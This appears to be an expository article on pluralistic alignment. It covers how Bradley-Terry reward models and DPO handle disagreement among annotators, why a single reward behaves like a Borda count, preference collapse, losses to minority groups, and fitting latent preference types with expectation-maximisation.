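# Latent preference types in pluralistic alignment: mixture models, committees and their risks

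## How preference data train a model, and what a preference type is

Pluralistic alignment is the part of AI alignment research that deals with disagreement among the people a system serves. For large language models, this disagreement appears in the training data. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Different people choose differently, but the usual training method reduces all their choices to one score per answer. Some researchers try to preserve the disagreement. They assume that users fall into a few types with different tastes, or lie at different points in a shared space of tastes, and that a user's choices give some evidence of their type, which nobody observes directly. Their methods change the usual training procedure in only one or two places, so this section describes that procedure first.

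### From choices to a trained model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into three phases. First, developers fine-tune a pre-trained language model on good examples of the task. Second, the fine-tuned model writes pairs of responses to many prompts, and human annotators mark the response they prefer in each pair. The developers use these marks to fit a reward model, a function $r(x,y)$ whose score predicts how much people will like a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Third, they adjust the language model so that its responses score well. In this phase the model is called the policy, and it is treated as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt.

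To get from choices to scores, the developers need an assumption about how the two are related. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

When the gap is zero, the two responses are equally likely to be chosen, and when it is 2, the better response wins 88% of the time. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula to Zermelo in 1929, who wrote of "playing strengths", and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. The formula can be derived by assuming that random noise with a certain distribution is added to each response's reward and that the person picks the response with the larger total. The same person may therefore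 answer the same question differently on two occasions. Fitting the model means choosing $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, because only differences enter the formula, so the comparisons don't measure absolute satisfaction.

The policy then maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

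$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, averaged here over prompts. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of response it was fitted on, and because without it the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The best policy has a closed form,

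$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

which makes it easy to see how strongly small differences can count. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the starting model's odds between two responses by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. (The symbol is treacherous across papers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the weight on the penalty as $\beta^{-1}$, so a large $\beta$ in their survey means a weak penalty.)

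Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning and fits the policy to the comparisons directly. Its implicit reward is $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, the scaled log-ratio of the new policy's probability for a response to the starting model's. The derivation solves the closed form above for $r$. This leaves an awkward normalising term, but the term depends only on the prompt and cancels when one subtracts one response's reward from another's. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that involves nothing except the two policies and the recorded pairs, with $y^+$ the preferred response and $y^-$ the other:

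$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{+} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{-} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-} \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

None of these formulas has an index for who made the choice. Halpern and colleagues observe that the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth.

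### Adding types

Suppose that 80% of a chatbot's users prefer detailed answers and 20% prefer short ones, and that nobody has recorded who is who. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, uses a similar example to illustrate tasks that have no single correct preference. The two groups are latent preference types, meaning unobserved groups of users who share roughly the same reward function. Suppose also that the detailed answer's reward is 2 points higher than the short answer's for the first type and 2 points lower for the second. Members of each type then choose the answer they prefer 88% of the time. Across the whole population, the detailed answer wins $0.8 \times 0.88 + 0.2 \times 0.12$, or about 73%, of comparisons.

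The general version of that sum is the mixture formula. With $K$ types,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \sigma\big(r_k(x,y_1) - r_k(x,y_2)\big), \qquad w_k > 0,\quad \sum_{k} w_k = 1,$$

where $r_k$ is the reward function of type $k$ and $w_k$ is its mixture weight, the estimated share of the population that belongs to it. Fang and colleagues call such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze". *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) carries the formula over to DPO and lets the weights vary with the prompt.

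Taken one comparison at a time, the formula is not much use. A single type whose members all see a gap of about 1 in favour of detail would also produce 73%. What separates the two accounts is that a user keeps the same type from one choice to the next. The probability of everything a user chose, over $n$ comparisons, is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \prod_{j=1}^{n} \sigma\big(r_k(x_j,y_j^{+}) - r_k(x_j,y_j^{-})\big),$$

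with the sum over types outside the product. Give every user five prompts of the kind just described. If there are two types, about 11% of users will pick the short answer all five times. If there is one type with a mild liking for detail, about 0.15% will. Methods that fit types exploit this kind of clumping within users, and they need some iterative procedure to do it, since the rewards and the memberships are both unknown at the start.

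### Older versions of the idea

Economists studying consumer choice had the same problem decades earlier and developed two kinds of model for it. A latent-class model assumes a small number of unobserved groups, each with its own tastes. A random-coefficient model, also called mixed logit, lets tastes vary continuously. Each person has their own weights on, say, price and fuel economy, and the analyst estimates how those weights are distributed across the population. The lecture slides *Discrete Choice Modeling* list the latent class as the discrete approximation and mixed logit as the continuous form. Work on language models has inherited this division. Some methods fit a handful of types, and others give each user a user vector, a short list of numbers that places the user in a continuous preference space.

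According to Train, an economist who wrote a standard textbook on the subject, mixed logit was first applied in two 1980 models of car demand. McFadden and Train later proved, in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, that under mild conditions a mixed logit can approximate any choice model based on random utility as closely as one likes. The result depends on how the analyst specifies the model. Chang, Narita and Saito (2022), in *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models*, identified the exact condition under which random-coefficient models are rich enough to do this, and found on real data that the approximation error can be large when the condition fails. A mixture that can fit almost any pattern of choices will also fit one that no real types produced, so a good fit is weak evidence that the types exist.

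Computer scientists came to the problem through work on recommendation. In *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015) assumed that users of the same type share one list of Bradley-Terry scores for a fixed catalogue of items. For each user, their algorithm subtracts each item's losses from its wins. It then clusters users by these net-win counts and fits one list of scores per cluster. Clustering the raw comparisons worked badly because each user had answered only a small fraction of the possible pairs. They also proved that putting a few users in the wrong cluster has little effect on the accuracy of the scores. A shop has a finite list of products that many customers have compared, but a chatbot's possible responses are practically unlimited, and two users may never judge the same pair. For language models, each type therefore needs a reward function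 that can also score responses nobody has rated.

### Groups, personas and mistakes

The evidence is against assuming that a fitted type is a social group, such as young people who want short answers or old people who want long ones. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, fine-tuned a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict how individual people would rate texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, using five datasets with 2,614 annotators and about 147,000 ratings. Including an annotator's age, gender, race and education in the input improved the predictions somewhat. Including an arbitrary identification number for the annotator improved them far more, and adding the demographics to the number gave almost no further improvement. For annotators absent from the training data, the demographic details barely helped. The small gain from demographics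 came mainly from people whose combination of attributes was unique in the data, so that a description such as "a woman, 40 to 44, with a college degree" identified a single person.

The annotators were all American and were rating texts, not choosing between a chatbot's answers. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite one earlier study in which demographics did better than identity numbers. Still, the result suggests that people judge in consistent ways that mostly do not follow census categories. The opposite mistake is to treat every component of a fitted mixture as a community. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that a component can predict choices well without matching any stable value or social group, and they recommend checking whether it survives resampling and new questions before naming it.

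A persona is a description that a user has stated or a researcher has made up, such as "a busy lawyer who wants the bottom line", and developers usually put it in the prompt. A type is inferred from people's choices. The two can conflict, as when someone asks for brevity but keeps picking the long answer. Wu and Bodhwani add that invented personas can't replace sampled respondents, and that no number of them will show how common each one is. A mixture weight estimates how common a type is.

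Mistakes are harder to distinguish, because an annotator who clicks carelessly also disagrees with the majority. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous two-way choices cannot identify the cause of disagreement. An even split could come from a population that chooses at random, from two firm camps of equal size, or from people who would all have declined to choose if allowed. Asking the same person twice helps. With the 80/20 numbers, two different users disagree about 40% of the time, while one user shown the same pair again changes their answer only 21% of the time. If everybody shared one mild and noisy preference for detail, both figures would be 40%. The gap between the two rates measures the lasting part of the disagreement, and it is zero when there are no types.

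Real annotators are noisier than this arithmetic may suggest. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, for pairs of nearly identical exchanges scored by the same person. In 136 of the 683 pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Some of this is random error that would average out, but in a second dataset, of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful on average. A mixture fitted to those ratings could plausibly produce a "lenient" type made up largely of people without settled views. Ghafouri and colleagues also describe a case that repeated questions would miss, in which one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another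 takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both are consistent, and they would look like two types although they have only answered different questions.

### Three senses of pluralism

Once the types are known, developers must still decide what a model should do with them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings of "pluralistic" as applied to models, and later work has largely kept its terms.

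Overton pluralism, named after the range of opinions a public regards as acceptable, means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question, either as a set or combined in one response. It suits requests for advice on contested matters, but someone has to decide what counts as reasonable, and a careless decision produces false balance. A steerable model answers faithfully from a given perspective when the user or developer specifies one. The risks are stereotyping and the choice of which perspectives to allow. Distributional pluralism means the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. This is useful for simulating a population or piloting a survey, but it also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

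For the chatbot with the 80/20 users, an Overton response might open with a two-line answer and continue with the details. A steerable model would write briefly for users who want brevity, if it could identify them. A distributional model would give everybody detailed answers 80% of the time and short ones 20% of the time, which would serve individuals poorly. If the style is independent of the user, a randomly chosen user gets the preferred style with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, compared with 0.80 if the model always gives detailed answers.

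Most methods that infer types aim for pluralism in the steerable sense. They produce a type-conditioned reward or policy, which takes the user's type or user vector as an extra input. Wu and Bodhwani class the version for individual users as personalisation, which they treat as related to but separate from pluralistic alignment, because predicting one user well does not show that a system represents a population. A model can also match a population's overall choices while mispredicting the people in it. In their example, two groups of equal size choose option A 80% and 20% of the time, and a model predicts 20% and 80% respectively. Its overall prediction of 50% is correct, but it is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

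## What a single reward does when users disagree

A reward model fitted to a divided population still gives each response one score, so the fitting has to settle the disagreement in some way, which developers seldom choose. Theorists have shown that, in an idealised case, the fitting amounts to applying the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century.

### The Borda count

Take one prompt and a distribution $D$ over the candidate responses that annotators compare. The Borda score of a response, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, is the chance that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn candidate:

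$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim D}\big[P(y \succ y')\big].$$

Suppose that the comparisons are unlimited and that the reward model can assign any score to any response. A Bradley-Terry fit then ranks the responses exactly by their Borda scores. The proof, which Halpern and colleagues give in a few lines, sets the derivative of the loss with respect to each score to zero. This yields

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big].$$

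The right-hand side depends on $y$ only through $r(y)$ and increases with it, so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward. Zermelo already had this equation, but only for choices that follow a Bradley-Terry model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the ranking result for RLHF with annotators whose preferences differ. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, proved the counterpart for DPO: ranking responses by the ratio of their probability under the new policy to their probability under the starting model gives the Borda order.

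A Borda score measures how often a response wins comparisons, not how strongly users prefer it. It favors compromises over divisive responses. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. The long and short summaries have a higher average reward than the medium one, 1.33 against 1, but the medium one ranks first because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of them. In another of their examples, 90% of users slightly prefer a response that the other 10% find offensive. The offensive response wins despite its lower average reward.

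Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a more realistic case, a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Their choices train the chatbot to leave the grant out, which slightly improves the answers for them and badly harms the students who need the money. The researchers also warn against fixing this by giving more weight to strong feelings, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

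The ranking also depends on $D$, and so on which responses the developers sampled. Shirali and colleagues construct a case with two types and three responses in which raising the third response's share of the candidates from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited comparisons. They found the same sensitivity in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. After estimating rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, they computed the Borda ranking of the four possible answers. The winner was an answer that each group ranked only second or third, and a modest change in the distribution of alternatives displaced it. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models make this problem worse because they tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer, each of which counts as a separate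 alternative.

Many developers also take a majority vote among the annotators of each pair before fitting the reward model. This replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of head-to-head contests they win. If a minority loses every vote, its preferences don't appear in the data.

### Two types, three responses

To illustrate the fitted reward with numbers, we can add a third response, a single line, to the example of the chatbot with the 80/20 users. The majority type rates the detailed answer 2 points above the short one and the short one 2 points above the single line. The minority type has the same gaps in the opposite direction. The table gives the probability that each type prefers the longer response, the probability in the mixed population, and the predictions of a single Bradley-Terry model fitted in two ways.

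| Pair | Majority type | Minority type | Mixed population | One model, fitted to adjacent pairs | One model, fitted to all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed over short | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.688 |
| Short over one line | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.688 |
| Detailed over one line | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.789 | 0.878 | 0.830 |

In a Bradley-Terry model, reward gaps add up. A 72.8% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.99, and two such gaps make 1.97, which implies a preference of 87.8%. The mixed population only reaches 78.9%, because at least 20% of it will nearly always reject the detailed answer, however large the gap becomes for everybody else. If the developers fit the model to all three pairs equally, its prediction for each pair is off by about 4 percentage points.

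A mixture of Bradley-Terry models is not, in general, a Bradley-Terry model. Shirali and colleagues prove this using a symmetry of the formula. In any Bradley-Terry model, the probabilities of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A have the same product as the probabilities of the three reverse preferences. In the mixed population, the two products are 0.112 and 0.058.

This misfit accounts for only a small part of the single model's error. In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) derive a lower bound on the prediction error of any single Bradley-Terry model in a mixed population, and the bound rises as the groups' rewards move apart. However, they compare the model with a predictor that is given the group behind each choice, so the bound also includes the error from not knowing the group. In the example, the two sources of error can be separated using log-loss, the average of minus the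 logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the choice people actually made. The single model fitted to all pairs has a log-loss of 0.566. A model with the correct mixed probabilities would get 0.562, and one given each user's type would get 0.274. That 0.274, about half of the single model's loss, comes from randomness in each user's own choices, and no model can remove it. Of the avoidable 0.292, only 0.004 comes from the misfit. The other 0.288 comes from not knowing who is choosing, which a better model of the pooled choices would not reduce.

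The misfit doesn't prove that there are types, either. Suppose everybody belonged to the majority type but clicked at random 40% of the time. Each probability would be $0.2 + 0.6\,\sigma(\cdot)$, exactly as in the 80/20 mixture of opposites, so the results for all three pairs would be the same.

### Preference collapse

The scores matter because of what the policy does with them. When a reward model reproduces the choices for a pair of responses perfectly, the gap between their rewards is the logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of choices that favour $y_1$. Putting this into the closed form for the best policy gives

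$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the starting model is equally likely to give either response and $\beta = 1$, the policy gives each response as often as the population prefers it. At $\beta = 0.1$, the population's odds are raised to the tenth power, so a 73% preference for detail becomes a policy that gives the detailed answer 99.995% of the time. A 51 to 49 split becomes about 60 to 40 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 98 to 2 at $\beta = 0.01$. With no penalty, the policy always gives the response that 51% prefer.

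In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) called the extreme outcome "preference collapse". They were mainly concerned with collapse under the KL penalty, though *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) later used the term for training without it. Xiao and colleagues argue that the bias persists even when the reward model represents people's choices perfectly, so collecting more comparisons will not remove it. The starting model also contributes, since the penalty pulls the policy towards whatever that model already favoured.

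To fix this, they replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over many responses. The best policy is then proportional to $\exp(r)$ and matches the fitted preferences. In practice, they restricted the bonus to responses that resemble natural language. The divergence between policy and reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, both small open models.

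A matching policy has the same weakness as distributional pluralism, because it varies its style without regard to who asked. In the two-answer example, the minority would still get the wrong style in nearly three out of four conversations.

### How much a minority loses

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, tried to put a lower bound on the damage to a subgroup. They assume that the reward is linear, $r(x,y) = \langle \phi, \psi(x,y) \rangle$, where $\psi(x,y)$ is a vector of features whose length is at most $D$ (here a number, not the distribution above) and $\phi$ is a vector of weights. Let $\phi_u$ be the weights that fit group $u$, $\phi^*$ the weights that fit everybody's pooled choices, and $w_u$ the group's share of the population. Their lemma is

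$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-w_u)}{4D}, \qquad \epsilon = \mathrm{TV}(p_u, p_j) - \max_{k \ne u} \mathrm{TV}(p_k, p_j).$$

TV is the total variation distance between two groups' choice probabilities. For a single pair of responses, it is the difference between the rates at which the groups choose the first one. The quantity $\epsilon$ measures how much further group $u$ is from some comparison group $j$ than any other group is. The bound applies when $\epsilon$ is positive. With only two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between them.

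The factor $1-w_u$ arises because the pooled probability is a weighted average, so it lies closer to the probabilities of larger groups. For the choice between a detailed and a short answer, the pooled probability of 0.728 is 0.152 away from the majority's probability and 0.609 away from the minority's.

The main theorem carries this over to the trained policy. It bounds the group's regret, meaning the reward it loses by getting the shared policy and not its own best one, with the KL penalty counted on both sides:

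$$\text{regret}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\beta^2 L_\pi} \cdot \frac{\epsilon\,(1-w_u)}{D^2}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty, and $\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix $\Psi^{\top}\Psi$, which is zero if some features are redundant. $L_\pi$ equals $1/c$, where $c$ is a lower limit on the probability that the policies give to any response.

One step in the proof fails as written because it assumes that the fitted reward reproduces the pooled probabilities exactly. The three-response example shows that a single Bradley-Terry model may be unable to do so. Subtracting the misfit from the bound $\epsilon(1-w_u)$ can repair the lemma. In the example, this correction matters little because the misfit is 0.04 on every pair, while the minority's distance from the pooled probabilities is at least 0.61. Where groups differ only slightly, the correction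 could reduce the bound to zero.

The theorem has a worse problem, because its derivation omits the squares on both $\epsilon(1-w_u)$ and $L_\pi$. Since $\epsilon(1-w_u)$ is below 1 and $L_\pi$ is above 1, the printed bound is larger than the argument supports. The bound is also tiny for any real language model, because any particular paragraph has a minute probability, which makes $L_\pi$ enormous. A simpler argument supports the qualitative conclusion. If two types' rewards differ by more than a constant, their best policies differ, so any policy they share is suboptimal for at least one of them, however developers train it.

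The experiments are better evidence of how large the effect can be. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play two groups of users. One group wanted answers an elementary school pupil could follow, and the other wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could understand. The researchers trained a single reward model on the two groups' preferences, mixed in different proportions, and tested how often it picked the response each group preferred.

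| Ratio of group sizes | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group | Plain mean | Mean weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

Most of the fall in accuracy for the minority comes early. When the minority is one third of users, the reward model predicts its preferences no better than a coin toss, and at 10:1 the model is wrong about the minority more often than it is right. Chakraborty and colleagues report the unweighted mean as total accuracy. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the accuracy a developer would measure on a random sample of users. It is practically the same at 10:1 as at 1:1, so the usual test of a reward model would not reveal that one group had lost out.

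They then trained policies on such rewards, starting from Tulu2-7B, and asked GPT-4 to compare their responses with the original model's on 50 prompts. At a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority, the trained policy won 55% of the time by the majority's standard and 45% by the minority's, so the minority would have been better off without the training. Two other pairs of groups, concise against informative and friendly against unfriendly, gave almost the same figures. With only 50 prompts, each figure is uncertain by roughly 7 percentage points. Simulated users with opposite instructions also have more clear-cut disagreements than real people do.

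In a smaller experiment, the groups' preferences did not conflict. Of the simulated annotators, 80% wanted positive film reviews of any length and 20% wanted short reviews of any tone, so a short, positive review would have satisfied everyone. The trained GPT-2 wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short.

### Predicting a spread of rewards

Developers who don't know their annotators' types could still try to find out where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes who the annotator is, the instructions they followed, and random error. Their method, distributional preference learning (DPL), predicts a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number.

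In one version the distribution is normal, with a mean $\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $s(y)$ that the model learns for each response. The probability of a choice is the chance that a draw from one distribution exceeds a draw from the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y_1) - \mu(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2 + s(y_2)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version puts probabilities on a fixed grid of reward values. Both learn from ordinary anonymous comparisons. The spread does not stand for a shortage of data, and it need not shrink as data accumulate.

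To summarise a whole dataset, they compute $r^2$, the share of the variation in reward that the responses account for. They tested it on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. For the normal version, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but fell to 0.53 when they combined the two and hid which was which. For the grid version, it fell from 0.63 and 0.53 to 0.41.

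They also tested DPL on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. The two versions of DPL did worse when they used the mean prediction, at 30.5% and 32.1%. Judging each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution, which penalises answers that one set of raters would hate, lowered the rates to 20.3% and 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness then fell from 68.2% to roughly 66%.

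The model can't predict what a particular user wants, because its input is only a prompt and a response. Two people who ask the same question get the same prediction. The formula also draws the two rewards independently, which discards the link between a person's tastes. Suppose DPL had recovered the right distributions for the 80/20 users, with 80% liking the detailed answer and 20% liking the single line. Independent draws would imply that 16% of people like both, when in fact nobody does. A wide spread also doesn't establish that people have lasting differences, since careless clicking can produce the same comparisons as two opposed types. In a talk, *Preference Learning in Alignment*, one of the method's co-authors describes its main use as detection, with developers going back to look at their data when the variance is high.

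### Where one reward is enough

A single reward works well when people mostly want the same thing. If everyone shares one reward function and differs only by Bradley-Terry noise, the Borda order matches the order of that reward and nobody loses anything. Siththaranjan and colleagues extend this to people whose rewards differ. If individual departures from the average reward follow the same distribution for every response and are independent across responses, the single reward still ranks responses by their average reward, given a mild condition on the shape of the distribution. Opposed types break the independence assumption, because a user who dislikes the detailed answer predictably likes the one-line answer.

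How often real data look like this depends on the task. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two well-known annotation projects, so people agreed on most comparisons. Shen and colleagues compared a single reward with a mixture that also received a description of what the user wanted. The single reward averaged 66% accuracy and the mixture 82% when the test labels came from nine different criteria, such as scientific rigour and humour. The single reward scored 88% on humour but 33% on scientific rigour, which is worse than chance. On RewardBench, a standard test of chat, safety and reasoning, the single reward scored 87.4% and the mixture 88.7%, so a developer who looked only at that test would have little reason to model preference types.

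On some questions, a shared answer is better even if people would choose differently. Shirali and colleagues give truth and safety as cases where a broadly accepted standard may matter more than individual taste. They add that a single policy is unavoidable when the user's preference type is unknown at the time of use.

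## Fitting a mixture of types by expectation-maximisation

Developers at first know neither each type's model nor its members, so they have to estimate both together. The standard procedure is expectation-maximisation (EM), which Dempster, Laird and Rubin described in general form in 1977. It starts from a rough guess, then alternates between improving the memberships and improving the models.

### The procedure, step by step

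1. Choose a number of types, $K$. Guess a model and a mixture weight for each type, making sure that the models differ.
2. For every user, compute the responsibilities, meaning the probability that the user belongs to each type if the current models and weights are right. This is the expectation step, or E-step.
3. Refit each type's model on everybody's comparisons, counting a user's comparisons in proportion to the user's responsibility for that type. Set each mixture weight to the average responsibility across users. This is the maximisation step, or M-step.
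4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

As long as the refitting succeeds, no round makes the recorded choices less probable under the mixture than they were before.

Take the chatbot with the 80/20 users, and suppose that the models and weights are already right, so that each type picks its favoured response 88% of the time. One user has made three comparisons, picking the short answer twice and the detailed answer once. The odds that this user belongs to the minority are

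$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.881^2 \times 0.119}{0.119^2 \times 0.881} \approx 0.25 \times 7.4 \approx 1.85,$$

which is a probability of about 0.65. In the next M-step, this user's comparisons count 65% towards the minority's model and 35% towards the majority's. If the user picks the short answer once more, the odds rise by another factor of 7.4 and the probability goes up to about 0.93. Picking a detailed answer divides the odds by the same factor, so all that matters here is how many more short answers than detailed ones the user has picked.

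Rare types start at a disadvantage because the mixture weight enters the odds. If the minority made up 1% of users instead of 20%, the same four choices would give a 0.36 probability of belonging to it. Among people who picked the short answer in both of two comparisons, majority users who had twice chosen against their usual preference would outnumber minority users by nearly two to one. A member of the 1% type needs about three comparisons, on average, to bring the odds to even. If the reward gap were 0.5 instead of the example's 2, it would take nearly 40. These calculations assume that EM has already found the right models.

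EM can be slow to find the types. Suppose an unlimited number of users each compare a detailed answer with a short one three times, and EM starts from two types of equal size, one slightly favouring short answers and the other slightly favouring detailed ones.

| | Minority type's share of users | Minority picks short | Majority picks short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
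| After 1 round | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| After 5 rounds | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| True values | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The first round moves the minority's model the wrong way because EM still assigns it a large share of the majority's comparisons. After five rounds, the model clearly represents people who like short answers, but EM still overstates their number by half. More comparisons per user would speed up convergence by pushing the responsibilities closer to 0 or 1.

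### Hard and soft assignment

Chakraborty and colleagues use a simpler E-step in MaxMin-RLHF. They place each user entirely in the type whose reward model gives that user's choices the highest probability:

$$k(i) = \arg\max_{k} \prod_{j} \sigma\big(r_k(x_{ij}, y_{ij}^{+}) - r_k(x_{ij}, y_{ij}^{-})\big),$$

where $j$ runs over the comparisons of user $i$. The M-step then fits each reward model only to the users in its cluster. They tested this on 60 training users played by GPT-4, half from each of two groups with opposite tastes, and told the algorithm that there were two types. After the fourth iteration, every user was in the correct cluster.

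This was an easy test, because the groups were equal in size and disagreed sharply. The assignment rule leaves out the mixture weights, which is harmless when the types are equally common but matters a great deal when one is rare. Suppose again that a type makes up 1% of users, that everyone makes three comparisons, and that both models are correct. The rule would put nearly 5% of users in the rare type's cluster, and four in five of them would belong to the majority. The next refit would train the rare type's model mostly on majority users' mistakes. Hard assignment also exaggerates differences when each user supplies little data. If each user made only one comparison, everyone who picked the short answer would land in one cluster and everyone else in the other, and each refitted model would predict its own cluster's choices with certainty.

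Soft assignment keeps the doubt. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, combine it with DPO, so that EM fits one policy per type and needs no separate reward models. They call the method EM-DPO. Let $C_{ij}$ be the set of responses that user $i$ saw in comparison $j$. The policy $\pi_k$ of type $k$ implies that the user picks $y_{ij}^{+}$ with probability

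$$P_k(i,j) = \frac{\rho_k(y_{ij}^{+})^{\beta}}{\sum_{y \in C_{ij}} \rho_k(y)^{\beta}}, \qquad \rho_k(y) = \frac{\pi_k(y \mid x_{ij})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_{ij})}.$$

With two responses, this is the probability inside the ordinary DPO loss. The set can also hold more, and Chidambaram and colleagues prove that choices among three options can reveal types that single two-way choices leave hidden. The E-step computes the responsibilities

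$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{w_k \prod_j P_k(i,j)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{K} w_\ell \prod_j P_\ell(i,j)},$$

and the M-step, with $n$ users, updates the weights and the policies:

$$w_k \leftarrow \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \gamma_{ik}, \qquad \pi_k \leftarrow \arg\max_{\pi_k} \sum_i \gamma_{ik} \sum_j \log P_k(i,j).$$

The policy update is ordinary DPO with each user's comparisons weighted by the user's responsibility. If the policies share parameters, developers have to train them together. Otherwise, they can train each one separately. EM produces $K$ policies, which Chidambaram and colleagues then merge into one using a regret-based rule.

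The formula for $\gamma_{ik}$ assumes that prompts carry no information about a user's type. This is reasonable when developers assign prompts at random, but it would fail for a deployed chatbot, because users write their own prompts. Someone who often asks for a one-line answer reveals something about their type before making any choice.

### What EM-DPO found in opinion polls

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the method on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey results by country. They simulated 1,500 training users, 15% from Britain, 20% from Indonesia, 30% from Mexico and 35% from Pakistan. Each user answered 32 questions by drawing from their country's published answers. For instance, a simulated Mexican user supported using the army against drug traffickers with probability 84%. The researchers paired each answer with a randomly chosen rejected one, which gave 48,000 comparisons.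 They then trained policies from Mistral 7B, a small open model, over five rounds of EM.

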